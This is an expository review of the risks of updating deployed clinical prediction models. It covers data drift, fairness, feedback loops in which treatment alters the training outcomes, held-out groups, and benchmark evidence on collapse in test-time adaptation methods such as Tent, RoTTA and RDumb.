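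Hospitals can avoid part of the delay by monitoring inputs instead of outcomes. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, used data from 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals to study a model that predicts death in hospital within two weeks. They replayed the period from March 2019 to August 2020, updating the model either at fixed intervals or when a monitor detected a change in the patients' data. Updating after an alarm worked better than leaving the model locked through the start of the pandemic. But when they trained for longer at each update, the model overfitted the recent data and lost what it had learned before. The monitor worked because the pandemic changed the inputs, but the updates still required known outcomes.

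### Who gains, and whose predictions change

An average improvement can leave some patients worse off. Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026), in *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates*, looked for this in records of 496 people under 20 with type 1 diabetes, from four American datasets. They used a logistic regression to predict whether a patient would have more than three long episodes of very high blood sugar in a week. They divided each dataset into six batches by date, with no patient in more than one, and compared four rules: never updating the model, refitting it on the newest batch, refitting it on a batch-sized random sample of all past records, and refitting it on all records so far.

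The average AUROC was about 0.61 both for the model that was never updated and for the one refitted on the newest batch, and about 0.64 or 0.65 for the other two, so none was a strong predictor. The model refitted on a random sample did better than the one refitted on the newest batch, although the sample contained no more records. Old data may still have been useful, or the random sample may have helped because it covered more people. The average batch contained only about 21 patients, each measured over many weeks, and a random sample of past weeks would include more patients. Twenty weeks of records from one child are less useful for predictions about other children than one week from each of twenty children.

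Bilionis and colleagues also measured fairness, in part by the gap between two groups in the share of truly high-risk weeks that the model detected.

| Groups compared | Never update | Newest batch | Random past sample | All past data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boys and girls | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Younger and older | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Parents' education | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
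| Family income | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

They write that refitting on the newest batch consistently widened the gaps between groups. Their averages support this only in part. Refitting on the newest batch left larger gaps than the two broader refits for age, education and income, but the smallest gap for sex. Compared with never updating, it widened the gap only for age, and by only 0.01. Refitting on all past data narrowed the gap in every row, so these figures do not support the idea that a locked model is fairer.

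An update can also reverse a prediction for an individual patient without changing the overall accuracy. Bilionis and colleagues found that up to 7% of predictions flipped between high and low risk from one version to the next. Frequent flips were more common among girls, older children and children from poorer or less educated families. For instance, 5.4% of patients from lower-income families had unstable predictions, compared with 3.6% of those from higher-income families. Some flips may have been corrections, but the study does not report how many. Even when a flip is a correction, a family that has to act on the prediction needs an explanation.

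The records came from clinical trials of diabetes treatments, so later batches may differ from earlier ones because of who enrolled. Bilionis and colleagues say their conclusions depend on context. They consider updates necessary but want developers to monitor stability and fairness as well as accuracy.

### What a replay leaves out

A replay can measure prediction errors but not harm to patients, because nobody acts on its predictions. A better-calibrated estimate of the risk of death helps a patient only if it leads to a better decision. Doctors who had seen different predictions might have treated patients differently, but the replay treats the outcomes as fixed, so it can't be used to study feedback loops. Northwell's triage teams used an earlier version of the survival calculator during the pandemic, so some of the recorded outcomes may already reflect decisions based on its predictions.

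Tests on old records miss most of the hazards of a working system. Nobody had a reason to corrupt the records to mislead a model that did not yet exist, so a replay does not test the effects of poisoning unless the researcher adds false data. It also avoids many of the engineering problems of updating, such as a broken data feed or the release of the wrong version. Vela and colleagues, for example, chose only datasets without missing records. The University of Michigan's infection model did slightly worse on its live feed than on cleaned records of the same patients. Davis and colleagues note that the licence for a commercial model may forbid a hospital to recalibrate it, even if recalibration performs well in a replay.

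The largest gap in these tests concerns rare bad updates. The lung-transplant replay included only 24 quarterly updates. Even if all 24 had been harmless and independent, they would rule out only a bad-update rate above about 12%, at 95% confidence. Such a replay could not distinguish between a rate of zero and the invented 5% rate used in the earlier comparison of net risk. A hospital can use its records to estimate how much a locked model loses through drift and to reject an updating rule that fails often, but not to show that serious failures are rare.

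## Simulations of models retrained on data they have influenced

Feedback loops arise when people act on a model's predictions and so change the outcomes the next version learns from. Replaying old records can't capture these loops. The EU's AI Act requires developers of systems that keep learning to reduce the risk of such loops. A hospital can't see what would have happened to the same patients without the model, so researchers have mostly studied the loops by simulating how staff respond to predictions.

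### A warning that erases its own evidence

Suppose a model predicts a 40% risk of deterioration for each of 100 patients, and 40 of them would deteriorate without extra treatment. Staff treat all 100 and prevent 25 of those cases. The records then show only 15 deteriorations, so a model retrained on them predicts a 15% risk for similar patients. If staff treat only patients whose predicted risk is above 20%, they don't treat the next 100 such patients, and 40 of them deteriorate.

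The outcome after that depends on how staff respond to the score. The table compares the 20% cut-off with a graded response, in which the number of cases prevented is proportional to the predicted risk. Each version of the model learns only from patients treated under the previous one.

| Version | Cut-off: predicted risk | Cut-off: cases per 100 | Graded: predicted risk | Graded: cases per 100 |
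|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40% | 15 | 40% | 15 |
| Second | 15% | 40 | 15% | 31 |
| Third | 40% | 15 | 31% | 21 |
| Fourth | 15% | 40 | 21% | 27 |
| After many | alternates | 15 or 40 | 25% | 25 |

Locking the original model would have kept the number of patients who deteriorate at 15 in every 100 throughout. Under the graded response, the retrained model ends up perfectly calibrated, predicting 25% for a group in which 25% deteriorate, but ten more patients in every 100 deteriorate than with the locked model.

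Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, prove that two patterns are possible when a hospital repeatedly replaces a risk score that already drives treatment. They assume that higher scores bring more intervention, that nothing else changes over time, and that each new version fits the latest records perfectly. If treatment responds gently enough to the score, successive scores converge on a value that matches the patient's risk after the treatment it prompts. If treatment responds too sharply, the scores tend towards alternating permanently between two values. Convergence does not generally give patients the best outcome. They also construct a case in which the fitting method improves with each version while the observed performance gets worse, so a hospital might reject a better method.

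The proof assumes perfect fitting, so better statistics or more data of the same kind would not solve the problem. The usual test before release would not catch it either, because the second version in the table matches the latest records exactly and would pass. Liley and colleagues therefore call the FDA's 2019 proposal to allow updates under a monitoring plan "potentially seriously flawed". They add that retraining in this way is safe when a score only informs patients about their prospects and nobody changes treatment because of it.

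### A mistake that comes true

The opposite loop arises when people act on a wrong prediction and their action makes it come true. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A hospital offers it only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model gives 9% to patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant, so they do not get the machine, and they die. The retrained model gives such patients 0%. Better machines might since have made the treatment worthwhile for them, but the hospital would have no data to show it.

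Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated this loop with about 31,000 intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital, dated from 1996 to 2019. About 10% of the patients died. The simulation ran as follows:

1. They trained a model to predict death and set its threshold so that it wrongly flagged 20% of survivors. This share is the false-positive rate.
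2. For each new batch of patients, the simulated doctors followed the model with a set probability, the level of trust.
3. When they followed a false alarm, the patient's recorded outcome changed from survival to death, as if the doctors had replaced treatment with palliative care.
4. They updated the model on these altered records, reset the threshold and repeated the process.

The loop is so strong because the model's false alarms are recorded as correct predictions. Suppose that in one batch of 1,000 patients, 100 would die anyway and the model wrongly flags 180 of the 900 who would otherwise survive. If doctors follow every flag, the records show 280 deaths, 180 of them caused by the model. Every flagged patient has died, so the records show no false alarms.

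When a model's predictions did not affect its later training data, updating it every year worked much better than training it on the first two years and then locking it. When they did, creating a feedback loop, the locked model did better. If users fully trusted the model's predictions, its false-positive rate kept growing with each update. In one test, the rate for a model trained on 100 patient stays rose from 20% to 46% after 30 new cases. With 1,000 stays in the original training set, the rate was still 19% after 20 new cases, by which point a statistical test could detect the loop. The correct old records dilute the false new ones. In a test with logistic regression, AUROC barely changed while the false-positive rate rose, because little had shifted except the decision boundary.

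The update rules that adapt fastest to real change did worst. Learning only from the newest batch was the worst, and refitting on only the past year was among the worst, although earlier work on the same hospital's data had favoured that method after a change of records system. Updating on all the data, including the original training set, limited the damage.

The rate rose much more slowly when the simulated doctors relied on their own judgement in some cases. Adam and colleagues also made the doctors trust the model less as its false-positive rate on its original data rose. This helped with one type of model, but not with another whose rising threshold made it look better on the old data, so the doctors trusted it more.

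### Remedies for copied errors

Several design changes reduced the damage in a second set of simulations, reported by Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022) in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*. These simulations added data on income and credit risk and mostly assumed that every false alarm became a recorded outcome. A threshold with an initial false-alarm rate of 9% instead of 19% gave better average results over the later years. With a false-positive rate of 20%, large neural networks declined faster than logistic regression because they could fit the false outcomes more closely. Standard regularisation techniques, which keep a network from fitting its data too closely, slowed the decline. Frequent updating did no extra harm as long as the old records stayed in the training set.

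Removing the false records was harder. Elaborate methods for finding them did no better than chance on the credit data. A crude rule, discarding every new case that the model had flagged, worked best on the hospital data in both studies. It may not work as well elsewhere, since in the 2020 study it improved AUROC even when there was no feedback loop to correct. Human review looks more promising. A model with a 20% false-positive rate declined less when only half of its errors entered the records than a model with a 10% rate whose errors all did. The simulated corrections also caught some confident errors, whereas a stricter threshold removes only borderline ones.

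A strong loop need not run out of control. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, analyses outcomes that consist of a part s that the model does not affect plus β times the model's prediction, where β measures the strength of the loop. Retraining with a penalty δ on large predictions gives

new prediction = (s + β × old prediction) / (1 + δ)

If β is 1.5 and there is no penalty, the predictions grow without limit. With δ = 1 they settle at 2s, which is the wrong size but still ranks the cases correctly. This fits Adam and colleagues' finding that regularisation slows the decline. If β varies from case to case, however, the final ranking can also be wrong. Patients who respond strongly to treatment can end up with lower scores than patients who started at lower risk but whom treatment doesn't help.

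### Two hospitals and three ways to interfere

Akhil Vaid and colleagues (2023) ran a larger simulation of the effects of successful treatment, using 130,000 intensive-care admissions at Mount Sinai in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. Their models predicted death or acute kidney injury within five days of admission. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) gives the main results.

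| Simulated situation | Effect |
|---|---|
| A hospital uses a model for death, then retrains it once | The model loses 9% to 39% of its specificity |
| A hospital uses a model for kidney injury, then builds a new model for death | The new model loses 8% to 15% of its specificity |
| A hospital uses both models at the same time | Each reduces the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28% |

Specificity is the share of patients without the outcome whom the model leaves unflagged. If a model starts at 80%, the largest loss in the first row would reduce its specificity to about 49% if the loss is relative, or 41% if it is in percentage points. Either way, the model would flag more than half of the patients without the outcome.

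The second row matters even to a hospital that never retrains its models. University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* explains that preventing a complication can also prevent a resulting death, which changes the records used to build a model that predicts death. In the last row, neither model is retrained. When staff act on one model's warning, the other model's inputs become out of date, so two locked models can make each other's predictions less accurate.

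### How much depends on the simulated staff

These simulations use real patients' records but rely on assumptions about how a model's predictions affect later records. Adam and colleagues describe theirs as a worst case. When their simulated doctors follow a false alarm, the patient always dies, and when the model misses a dying patient, the error never affects the records. Real doctors override alarms, and patients sometimes survive poor decisions. Users' trust in a model also changes with experience. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, cite a sepsis warning system whose users were more or less likely to respond depending on their earlier dealings with it.

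A simulation can show that a feedback loop would do damage under stated conditions, but not how often those conditions occur. It can also compare updating rules on identical patients, which no hospital could do. The range from 9% to 39% for a single retraining is too wide to use in estimating net risk for any particular hospital. Direct evidence is scarce. Adam and colleagues cite one analysis of real prices, which found that the property website Zillow's automatic valuations amplified errors in the housing market. The usual silent trial before release can't reveal a loop, because staff don't see the model's output.

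### A frozen model is hard to judge too

A locked model does not learn from the misleading records, but people still use them to evaluate it. If 100 patients with a predicted and actual risk of 10% are added to the 100 flagged patients from the first example, the model's AUROC without treatment is 0.70. When treatment prevents 25 cases in the flagged group, AUROC falls to 0.56, and the model seems to overestimate the flagged patients' risk by 25 percentage points. A committee that looked only at these figures might withdraw a model that had helped prevent 25 cases.

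A model's measured performance can also improve while patients do worse. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that used to give palliative radiotherapy to every patient with end-stage cancer, but now gives it only to those a model expects to live longest. These are the patients with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the patients who lose the treatment are the ones it would have helped. They die sooner, the survival gap between the groups widens, and the locked model's AUROC rises. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove, for a simplified setting, that if a model is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts acting on its predictions, using it has not changed patients' outcomes.

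One way around this is to monitor only untreated patients, whose outcomes the model's warnings have not altered. Feng and colleagues show that this can work for monitoring calibration if doctors' reasons for treating are recorded, or if the bias in their choices stays constant. But if doctors treat nearly everyone the model flags, few untreated high-risk patients remain to check its predictions against, so doctors who trust a model too much can take longer to discover that it has gone wrong.

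### Breaking the loop, and who pays for it

Vaid and colleagues recommend that hospitals record which patients' care a prediction influenced, which places no burden on patients. Balcarcel and colleagues add that a record of how often staff followed the advice helps to explain an apparent decline in accuracy. If staff usually follow a model's advice and its accuracy then drops, the model may be succeeding. But the records only identify the affected data, and a developer who discards those cases loses most of the high-risk patients.

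Causal adjustment is a way to estimate what would have happened without treatment. Balcarcel and colleagues favour models that predict a patient's outcome under each possible treatment, ideally fitted to data from randomised trials. Models fitted to ordinary records depend on the assumption that no unrecorded reason for treatment also affects the outcome. If staff treated all 100 flagged patients, there is no untreated group to compare them with, and if they left 20 untreated, those were probably the patients who looked safest.

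Hardt gives a way to calculate the untreated risk without any untreated patients. In the graded example, the prediction fell by 25 points and then rose by 15.6. The ratio of the second change to the first, −0.625, is the strength of the response, and 15 + 0.625 × 40 recovers the untreated risk of 40%. To get these numbers, the hospital would have to deploy a misleading version of the model and then retrain it. Hardt also notes that the calculation fails without further assumptions when the environment changes over time, which is usually why a hospital wants to update its model.

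The most direct remedy is a held-out group, a random set of patients for whom staff see no score and whose outcomes are used to train the next version. In *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022) concede that this looks ethically doubtful but argue that refusing to do it can be worse. If 1,000 patients like those in the example arrive each year, holding out 100 of them leads to about 25 preventable deteriorations, while retraining on everyone leads to about 96 once the graded response has settled. A smaller group would mean fewer deteriorations among held-out patients but a poorer estimate, and even 100 patients are enough to estimate a 40% risk only to within about ten percentage points either way. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that with a well-chosen group size, total harm grows more slowly than the population, so eight times as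 many patients mean only about four times the harm.

Their case depends on drift, because if patients' untreated risk has not changed, the original locked model imposes no extra burden and is better than both alternatives. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues assume that it does change, and the hospital can't easily check this without untreated patients. Their main example is a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. Women in the held-out group would get the best care available without the score, but some who needed aspirin would not get it, so that later patients could have a more accurate score. By Sparrow and colleagues' argument, that makes them research subjects. If those at highest risk refuse to take part more often than others, the group is no longer random, and the next version of the score will again underestimate risk.

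## Benchmark experiments on adaptation without labels

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues accept some harm to a held-out group because a model needs trustworthy outcomes to learn from. In test-time adaptation, the model learns only from its inputs and its own predictions, so it needs no such outcomes. Most of the evidence about the safety of this method comes from benchmarks, which are public collections of test cases with known correct answers, or labels. Researchers hide the labels from the model while it adapts, then use them to count its mistakes.

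Most of these benchmarks consist of photographs that researchers have damaged on purpose. ImageNet contains photographs in 1,000 categories, and CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in 10. To make ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C, Hendrycks and Dietterich took photographs that each collection keeps out of training and applied 15 kinds of damage, including noise, blur, fog and compression, at five levels of severity. A model's accuracy is the share of images it puts in the right category.

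### How Tent works

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, introduced a method that much later work extends or tries to repair. It applies to neural networks with normalisation layers. Inside such a network, each layer turns the image into many channels, sets of numbers that each respond to some feature, such as an edge or a furry texture. A normalisation layer then rescales every number x in a channel:

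x′ = γ × (x − μ) / σ + β

Here μ and σ are the channel's mean and standard deviation, and γ and β are a scale and a shift that the network learned in training. A locked model keeps all four at their training values. Tent changes them during use, one batch of images at a time:

1. It discards the old μ and σ and computes new ones from the batch.
2. The network predicts a probability for each category for each image, and the user receives these predictions.
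3. Tent computes the entropy of each prediction, a measure of its uncertainty, and averages over the batch.
4. It changes every γ and β slightly in the direction that lowers the average entropy. These make up less than 1% of the network's parameters.
5. The next batch goes through the changed network.

The first step can undo a simple change by itself. If fog adds 2 to every number in a channel, the new mean is also 2 higher, and subtracting it removes the effect of the fog. Only the fourth step involves learning, and it depends on the entropy

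H = −Σ p × ln p

where the sum runs over the categories. Suppose the network gives an image a probability of 0.6 for dog and 0.4 for cat, an entropy of 0.67. If an update changes these to 0.9 and 0.1, the entropy falls to 0.33, so the update counts as progress. If the animal is a dog, it is progress. If it is a cat, a hesitant mistake has become a confident one, and the score improves just as much, because the correct answer doesn't appear in the formula.

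Wang and colleagues had reason to expect good results on average, because lower-entropy (more confident) predictions on damaged images were more often right. They also point out that entropy on a single image can be minimized trivially by putting all the probability on the category the network already rates most likely. Tent makes this harder by averaging entropy over a batch of images that share the same γ and β. But a network that calls every image an airplane with probability 1 also has an average entropy of 0, the best possible score.

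In tests by Wang and colleagues, Tent reached 56.0% accuracy on ImageNet-C, compared with 50.1% from the first step alone and 49.8% for a network specially trained to resist noise. Tent failed on a larger change, lowering the accuracy of a network trained on handwritten digits from 28.7% to 20.2% on photographed house numbers. The tests restarted from the source model for each kind and severity of damage, so they do not show what happens when the updates continue for a long time.

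### Updates that the model did not need

In *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026) separated the effect of the first step from the effect of learning. They tested all 75 combinations of damage type and severity in CIFAR-10-C, with 10,000 images for each.

| Severity of damage | Source model | New μ and σ only | Tent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (mildest) | 86.9% | 90.4% | 90.9% |
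| 3 | 74.9% | 86.5% | 87.6% |
| 5 (worst) | 56.5% | 79.6% | 81.4% |

Across all combinations, Tent gained 13.3 percentage points over the source model, and recomputing the means (μ) and standard deviations (σ) alone gained 12.2. The learning step therefore added about one point, though it added about six on ImageNet-C. With recomputing alone, each batch gets its own μ and σ, so a mistake on one batch cannot affect the next, but the learning step carries changes from batch to batch, so errors can build up.

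Tent did worse than the source model on six of the 75 combinations, and the first step alone did worse on seven. These were mostly mild changes in brightness, fog, contrast or focus, where the source model was already right at least 90% of the time. On slightly brighter images, for example, Tent lost 1.1 points. If a camera takes mostly clear pictures, on which adaptation loses 1.1 points, and a few very bad ones, on which it gains 24.9, adaptation helps overall only if more than about 4% of the pictures are very bad. However, Wang and colleagues found no loss on undamaged ImageNet images.

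One remedy is to learn only from selected images. *EATA*, a 2022 method, skips predictions with high entropy because learning from them can hurt performance, according to *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024). *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023) describes a successor, SAR, which also searches for parameter values at which small changes have little effect on the entropy. Wrong predictions can still pass the filter if their entropy is low enough. With ten categories, the usual cut-off is an entropy of 0.92, so the network would still learn from the cat that it called a dog with probability 0.6. The filter can also remove too much. In the tests by Guha Majumdar and Saha, EATA's accuracy differed from that of the first step alone by only 0.09 points on average, which suggests that it had learned very little.

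### Batches with one kind of image

The first step assumes that a batch contains a normal mixture of categories. Suppose a channel averages 8 for animals and 2 for vehicles. In an evenly mixed batch the mean is 5, so animals are above it and vehicles below. If the next batch contains only animals, the mean is 8, and subtracting it centers the animals at 0 and removes the signal that identified them. A batch of chest X-rays from a ward full of pneumonia patients could lose the signs of pneumonia in the same way. An attacker who can add images to a batch could cause this deliberately.

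*Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios* (Hoang, Vo and Do, 2023) tested adaptation methods by sending them images of the same category in runs. The source model's accuracy on the worst damage in CIFAR-10-C was 56.5%. Five adaptation methods, including EATA, scored between 18% and 28% on their first pass through the 15 kinds of damage, where guessing would have scored 10%. RoTTA, a method designed for such streams, scored 75.4%. It keeps a small store of recent images, balanced across the categories it has predicted, and learns from the store instead of the latest batch.

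The damage depends on the number of categories. In Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, sending ImageNet-C images in uneven runs lowered nearly every method's accuracy by less than half a point, probably because each batch still contained many of the 1,000 categories. A medical model that chooses between ill and well is more like the CIFAR-10 case.

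### How errors build up

RoTTA did well at first, but its accuracy later fell. A surveillance camera records the same lighting conditions every day. To simulate this kind of repetition, Hoang and colleagues ran each method through the same 15 kinds of image corruption 20 times and recorded its accuracy on each pass.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C, pass 1 | CIFAR-10-C, pass 20 | ImageNet-C, pass 1 | ImageNet-C, pass 10 | ImageNet-C, pass 20 |
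|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 56.5% | 56.5% | 18.0% | 18.0% | 18.0% |
| RoTTA | 75.4% | 29.7% | 31.7% | 3.4% | 0.4% |
| TRIBE | 84.7% | 82.0% | 36.4% | 20.2% | 0.1% |
| PeTTA | 75.7% | 77.0% | 34.7% | 40.0% | 39.8% |

On CIFAR-10-C, RoTTA fell below the source model on the seventh pass. By the twentieth it had collapsed, putting nearly all images into a few categories and labeling almost every animal a deer and vehicles airplanes. Categories that the source model already represented in similar ways were the most likely to merge, so a medical system that collapsed would be most likely to merge the diseases that look most alike.

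Hoang and colleagues explain the process with a small model that sorts numbers into two groups. The true groups are bell curves centred on 0 and 2, and the model repeatedly re-estimates each centre from the numbers it has assigned to that group. It stays accurate when its mistakes in the two directions balance. The researchers then changed 10% of its correct "upper group" labels to "lower group". These mislabelled numbers raise the estimated centre of the lower group. If that centre moves from 0 to 0.4 while the other stays at 2, the halfway point between them moves from 1 to 1.2, and the share of the upper group that falls on the wrong side rises from 16% to 21%. Those new mistakes raise the centre again. Eventually the model assigns every number to the lower group, whose estimated centre is then 1.

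In a real network the skew can come from distribution shift or from runs of one category. Hoang and colleagues propose PeTTA, which measures how far the network's internal features have moved from those of the source model. As the distance grows, PeTTA learns more slowly and pulls the parameters back more strongly. It was stable for all 20 passes, but it needs a small set of images like those in the original training data. They do not claim that it rules out the accumulation of errors.

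### Tests that ended too soon

TRIBE, at first the best method in the table, was still more accurate than the source model on ImageNet-C after ten passes, so a researcher who stopped testing there would have recommended it. Its accuracy then fell to 15.0% on the eleventh pass, 3.5% on the twelfth and 0.6% on the thirteenth.

Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *RDumb*, had already shown that the field's usual tests were too short. At the time, researchers commonly joined the worst level of each kind of damage into one stream of 750,000 images. Press and colleagues built a longer benchmark, Continually Changing Corruptions (CCC), in four steps:

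1. They applied two kinds of damage to each ImageNet photograph, each at a severity between 0 and 5 in steps of 0.25.
2. They measured the accuracy of an unadapted network on 5,000 photographs for each combination.
3. They used these measurements to plan streams in which one kind of damage fades while another grows, and the unadapted network's accuracy stays close to a target of 34% (Easy), 17% (Medium) or 2% (Hard).
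4. They ran every method on 7.5 million images per stream, with nine streams at each level.

Because the difficulty stays constant, a steady fall in accuracy must come from the adaptation and not from harder images.

| Method | Usual stream | CCC-Easy | CCC-Medium | CCC-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 18.0% | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| New μ and σ only | 31.5% | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
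| Tent | 15.6% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| CoTTA | 34.0% | 14.9% | 7.7% | 1.1% |
| ETA | 43.8% | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| EATA | 41.8% | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| Tent-style learning with resets (RDumb) | 46.5% | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

Press and colleagues tested seven published methods that learn, and all but EATA fell below the source model on at least one level of CCC. Recomputing μ and σ, which involves no memory of earlier data, stayed above it on every level. ETA is EATA without its penalty for moving important parameters away from their original values, a penalty related to elastic weight consolidation. The penalty seemed to lower accuracy by two points on the usual stream, but on CCC-Medium EATA reached 35.4% and ETA only 1.1%. With a different type of network, a vision transformer, even EATA did worse than the source model (38.5% against 42.0% on CCC-Medium).

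Their own method, RDumb, learns in the same way as ETA but restores all the source model's parameters after every 1,000 batches of 64 images. It matched or beat every other method they tested. Resets work because the model adapts quickly. On a new kind of image damage, ETA's accuracy peaked after about 200 batches, then fell more slowly than it had risen. In preliminary tests, accuracy was 42.1% with resets every 125 batches, 46.7% with resets every 1,000 and 46.4% with resets every 2,000, so the interval mattered little once it was long enough.

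A reset also limits how long a bad update can do harm. In the earlier comparison of net risk, m was the time a bad release stayed in use before staff noticed and withdrew it. Regular resets remove a bad update even if nobody notices it. This helps because the warning signs may come late. In Press and colleagues' experiments, the network's parameters grew rapidly only after its accuracy had collapsed.

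The evidence against collapse is weaker because it comes from a short test. Guha Majumdar and Saha ran Tent, EATA and the first step alone through 256 batches from six kinds of damage, without resets, and saw no decline. Tent was two points better on noisy images the second time it processed them. But 256 batches is only slightly more than the 200 that ETA needed to reach its peak. A later study ran Tent on the full CIFAR-10-C sequence repeated 20 times, about three million images, and found that its accuracy was 20.1%, compared with 56.5% for the source model.

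Lim and colleagues (2026) compared 13 earlier methods and combinations of methods on CCC. Eight did worse than the source model on at least one level, usually the hardest. The problem also occurs with text. In *CTTA-T*, Liu, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested a language model on a sequence of question-answering tasks that included spelling errors, speech-recognition errors and foreign languages. Without adaptation, the model gave exactly the right answer 55.9% of the time on a sequence of 11 tasks. With Tent, it scored 36.0%, 19.7% or 8.3%, depending only on the order of the tasks. All six existing methods did worse on average than no adaptation, while the paper's new method did 1.6 points better. The component that helped the new method most randomly restored some parameters to their original values. Without it, the method's average score fell from 55.9% to 47.6%.

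### Settings that nobody can check

To adapt a model, a developer has to choose the size of each learning step, the number of images in a batch and the cut-off for uncertain predictions. In ordinary training, the developer tries several values and keeps those with which the model makes the fewest mistakes on labelled examples. Test-time adaptation assumes that no labelled examples exist for the new conditions.

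Poorly chosen settings can destroy most of a model's accuracy. In *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026) multiplied the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, by ten. CoTTA's accuracy on 20 repetitions of ImageNet-C fell from 52.8% to 4.1%. Press and colleagues found that raising EATA's entropy cut-off from 0.4 to 0.7 of its maximum reduced the method's accuracy almost to the level of guessing. With batches of 10 images instead of 64, even the first step loses accuracy, because a mean based on 10 images is less reliable. A clinic that sees patients one at a time would have to wait for a batch to fill or rely on a much worse estimate.

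Reported results for PeTTA vary widely. On CCC-Medium, where the source model scores about 17%, PeTTA's inventors reported an average accuracy of 36%. Lim and colleagues measured 22.6%, and Sójka and colleagues measured 13.4%, below the source model. All three groups used the same method and benchmark, so the differences probably come from settings and implementation. A hospital without labels couldn't tell which of these accuracies it was getting.

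Benchmark scores may overstate how well these methods would work in the field, even when researchers follow the rules. Press and colleagues chose their reset interval using labelled images with four kinds of damage that they left out of the main test. Lim and colleagues chose their settings on a small labelled part of CCC-Hard, the difficulty level where their method then showed its largest gain. In both cases the tuning conditions closely resembled the test conditions. To tune a method this way in the field, someone would need labelled examples of conditions that have not yet occurred.

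### Moving teachers and frozen teachers

Many methods try to stabilise learning with two copies of the model. One copy, the student, updates on every batch. The other, the teacher, supplies the answers that the student learns to match, and after each batch the teacher moves slightly towards the student:

new teacher = 0.999 × old teacher + 0.001 × student

This moving average smooths out a single bad update but not a persistent error. After 1,000 batches, the original model makes up 37% of the teacher, and after 5,000 batches, less than 1%. The rest comes from past students, which learned from earlier versions of the same teacher.

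Sójka and colleagues compared this design with a teacher whose parameters never change, using two kinds of learning signal. The consistency signal trains the student to give the same prediction as the teacher when the two receive different versions of an image. The contrastive signal trains the network to represent two altered copies of one image alike and different images differently.

| Signal | Teacher | ImageNet-C, one pass | ImageNet-C, 20 passes | CCC |
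|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Source model, no adaptation | 18.0% | 18.0% | 16.8% |
| Consistency | Moving average | 27.3% | 7.9% | 1.6% |
| Consistency | Frozen | 28.8% | 31.3% | 27.2% |
| Contrast | Moving average | 35.5% | 22.1% | 5.8% |
| Contrast | Frozen | 35.4% | 36.9% | 31.8% |

The two teachers performed almost equally on a single pass, and the failure appeared only in the longer tests. The frozen teacher also makes mistakes, but they do not compound because the student's errors cannot make the teacher worse.

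The frozen teacher is not quite a locked model, because it still recomputes μ and σ for every batch. In the same study, recomputing them without any learning gave 31.4% over the 20 passes and 27.3% on CCC. The frozen teacher prevented the collapse, but a student that learned from it through consistency did no better than recomputing μ and σ alone. The contrast signal did produce a gain of about five points.

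Sójka and colleagues then froze the teacher in four published methods and tested them on long streams from five benchmarks, with two batch sizes. The original versions ended at least one point below the source model in 21 of the 40 cases, and the versions with a frozen teacher did so in three. But freezing the teacher made CoTTA worse on 20 passes of ImageNet-C in batches of 64, where it scored 35.4%, compared with 52.8% with its original moving teacher.

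A measure of forgetting suggests that the benefit of a moving teacher might not last. The negative flip rate is the share of images that the source model classified correctly and the adapted model gets wrong. In CoTTA with a moving teacher, it rose with every repetition, even though overall accuracy was high, while with a frozen teacher it stayed constant. Sójka and colleagues also tried a teacher that moved ten times more slowly. It did better than the frozen one over 20 repetitions but much worse by 100, so slower averaging delays the loss of the original model without preventing it.

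### When to go back, and to what

Resets and frozen teachers both need a stored copy of the source model. A full reset also discards the useful things the model has learned. In Lim and colleagues' tests, accuracy dropped after each of RDumb's resets and took time to recover. When the kinds of damage changed at irregular intervals on CCC-Hard, adding resets at fixed intervals to ROID, a strong method, lowered its accuracy from 16.5% to 16.0%.

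Lim and colleagues time resets by how strongly each batch's predictions concentrate on a few categories. If the concentration rises above its running average, their method resets the layers nearest the output, where errors tend to appear first, and resets more layers when the rise is larger. On the standard CCC-Hard benchmark, ROID scored 15.4% with fixed resets and 22.2% with this method.

Without labels, it is hard to tell whether a model that predicts mostly one category is collapsing or the batch really contains mostly that category. Lim and colleagues found that resetting the model too readily did little harm and sometimes improved accuracy, because learning from a one-sided batch is risky even when the predictions are right. Deciding when to reset is therefore easier than in periodic retraining, where restoring an old version unnecessarily can bring back the effects of drift.

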